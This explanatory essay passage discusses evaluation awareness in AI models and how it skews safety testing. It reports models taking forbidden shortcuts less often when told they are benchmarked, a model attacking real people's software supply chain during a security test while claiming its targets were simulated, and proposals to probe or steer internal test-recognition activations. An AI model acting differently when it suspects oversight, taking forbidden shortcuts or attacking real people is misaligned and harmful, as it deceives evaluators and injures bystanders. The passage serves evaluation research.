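Tests could understate how often a model misbehaves if the model can recognise them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs it classifies as having real consequences, and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 96% of test runs, evaluators will see misbehaviour in only 0.4% of them. A model that misbehaves 0.4% of the time, whether or not it is being tested, would produce the same rate. In real use, the first model would misbehave 25 times as often as the second if it never classified a real run as a test.

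The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 is like the first model. A model can consider that something may be a test without believing it, and it can believe it and still behave as usual. Evaluators need to know how much the belief changes behaviour.

One way to test a neural network for agency is to vary what it believes while keeping the task the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. In one condition, the prompt began with an extra line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

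| Model | Shortcuts without the line | Shortcuts with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line hardly affected the older model but cut the newer one's rate by about four-fifths. The author calls the results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work and the line was an obvious clue. The results show that a belief about testing can matter in this environment, but not how large the effect is in others. Comparing the line with an equally unusual one that doesn't mention testing would help separate the effect of the message from that of an odd prompt.

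This complicates the adaptation test described earlier. A researcher has to tell the model that its actions now have different effects, but the announcement may also make the model suspect a test. If its behaviour changes, the researcher can't tell whether it is responding to the new effects or to the suspicion of being tested. To separate them, the researcher could give a comparison group an equally detailed announcement about a change that doesn't affect which action is best. A shift in behaviour would then count as adaptation to the new effects only if it were larger than the shift in the comparison group.

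Even the response to the testing line has two possible explanations. Fable 5.2 may have worked out that cheating has different consequences when someone is measuring it, which would look like the adaptation that Kenton and colleagues associate with agents. Or training may have taught it to behave well after phrases like this, without any reasoning about consequences. To distinguish between these, the researcher could tell the model that nobody would ever see the benchmark's results. The model might then go back to cheating if it was responding to consequences, but would not if it was responding to the phrase.

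Examining a model's internal states could help when its words do not reveal what it suspects. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an automated investigator examine the model's internal states during behavioural audits, and an automated judge score the findings. In 43% of transcripts, the judge concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that these figures do not show the direction or size of the effect. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or might take more risks because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

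Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals to deal with this problem. They could then change the activations associated with recognising a test and see whether the model behaves differently, as evaluators did with Claude Mythos Preview. This is closer to the experiment needed than reading the model's reasoning is. But the change might also affect other things, such as how cautious the model is, so evaluators need to compare its effects with those of similar-sized changes to unrelated activations.

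A model's stated belief that it is in a simulation may also be a poor explanation of its behaviour. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated too, but gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

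They therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it thinks the situation is simulated. Good behaviour under the same suspicion deserves less weight, because a model that behaves well only in tests would also produce it.
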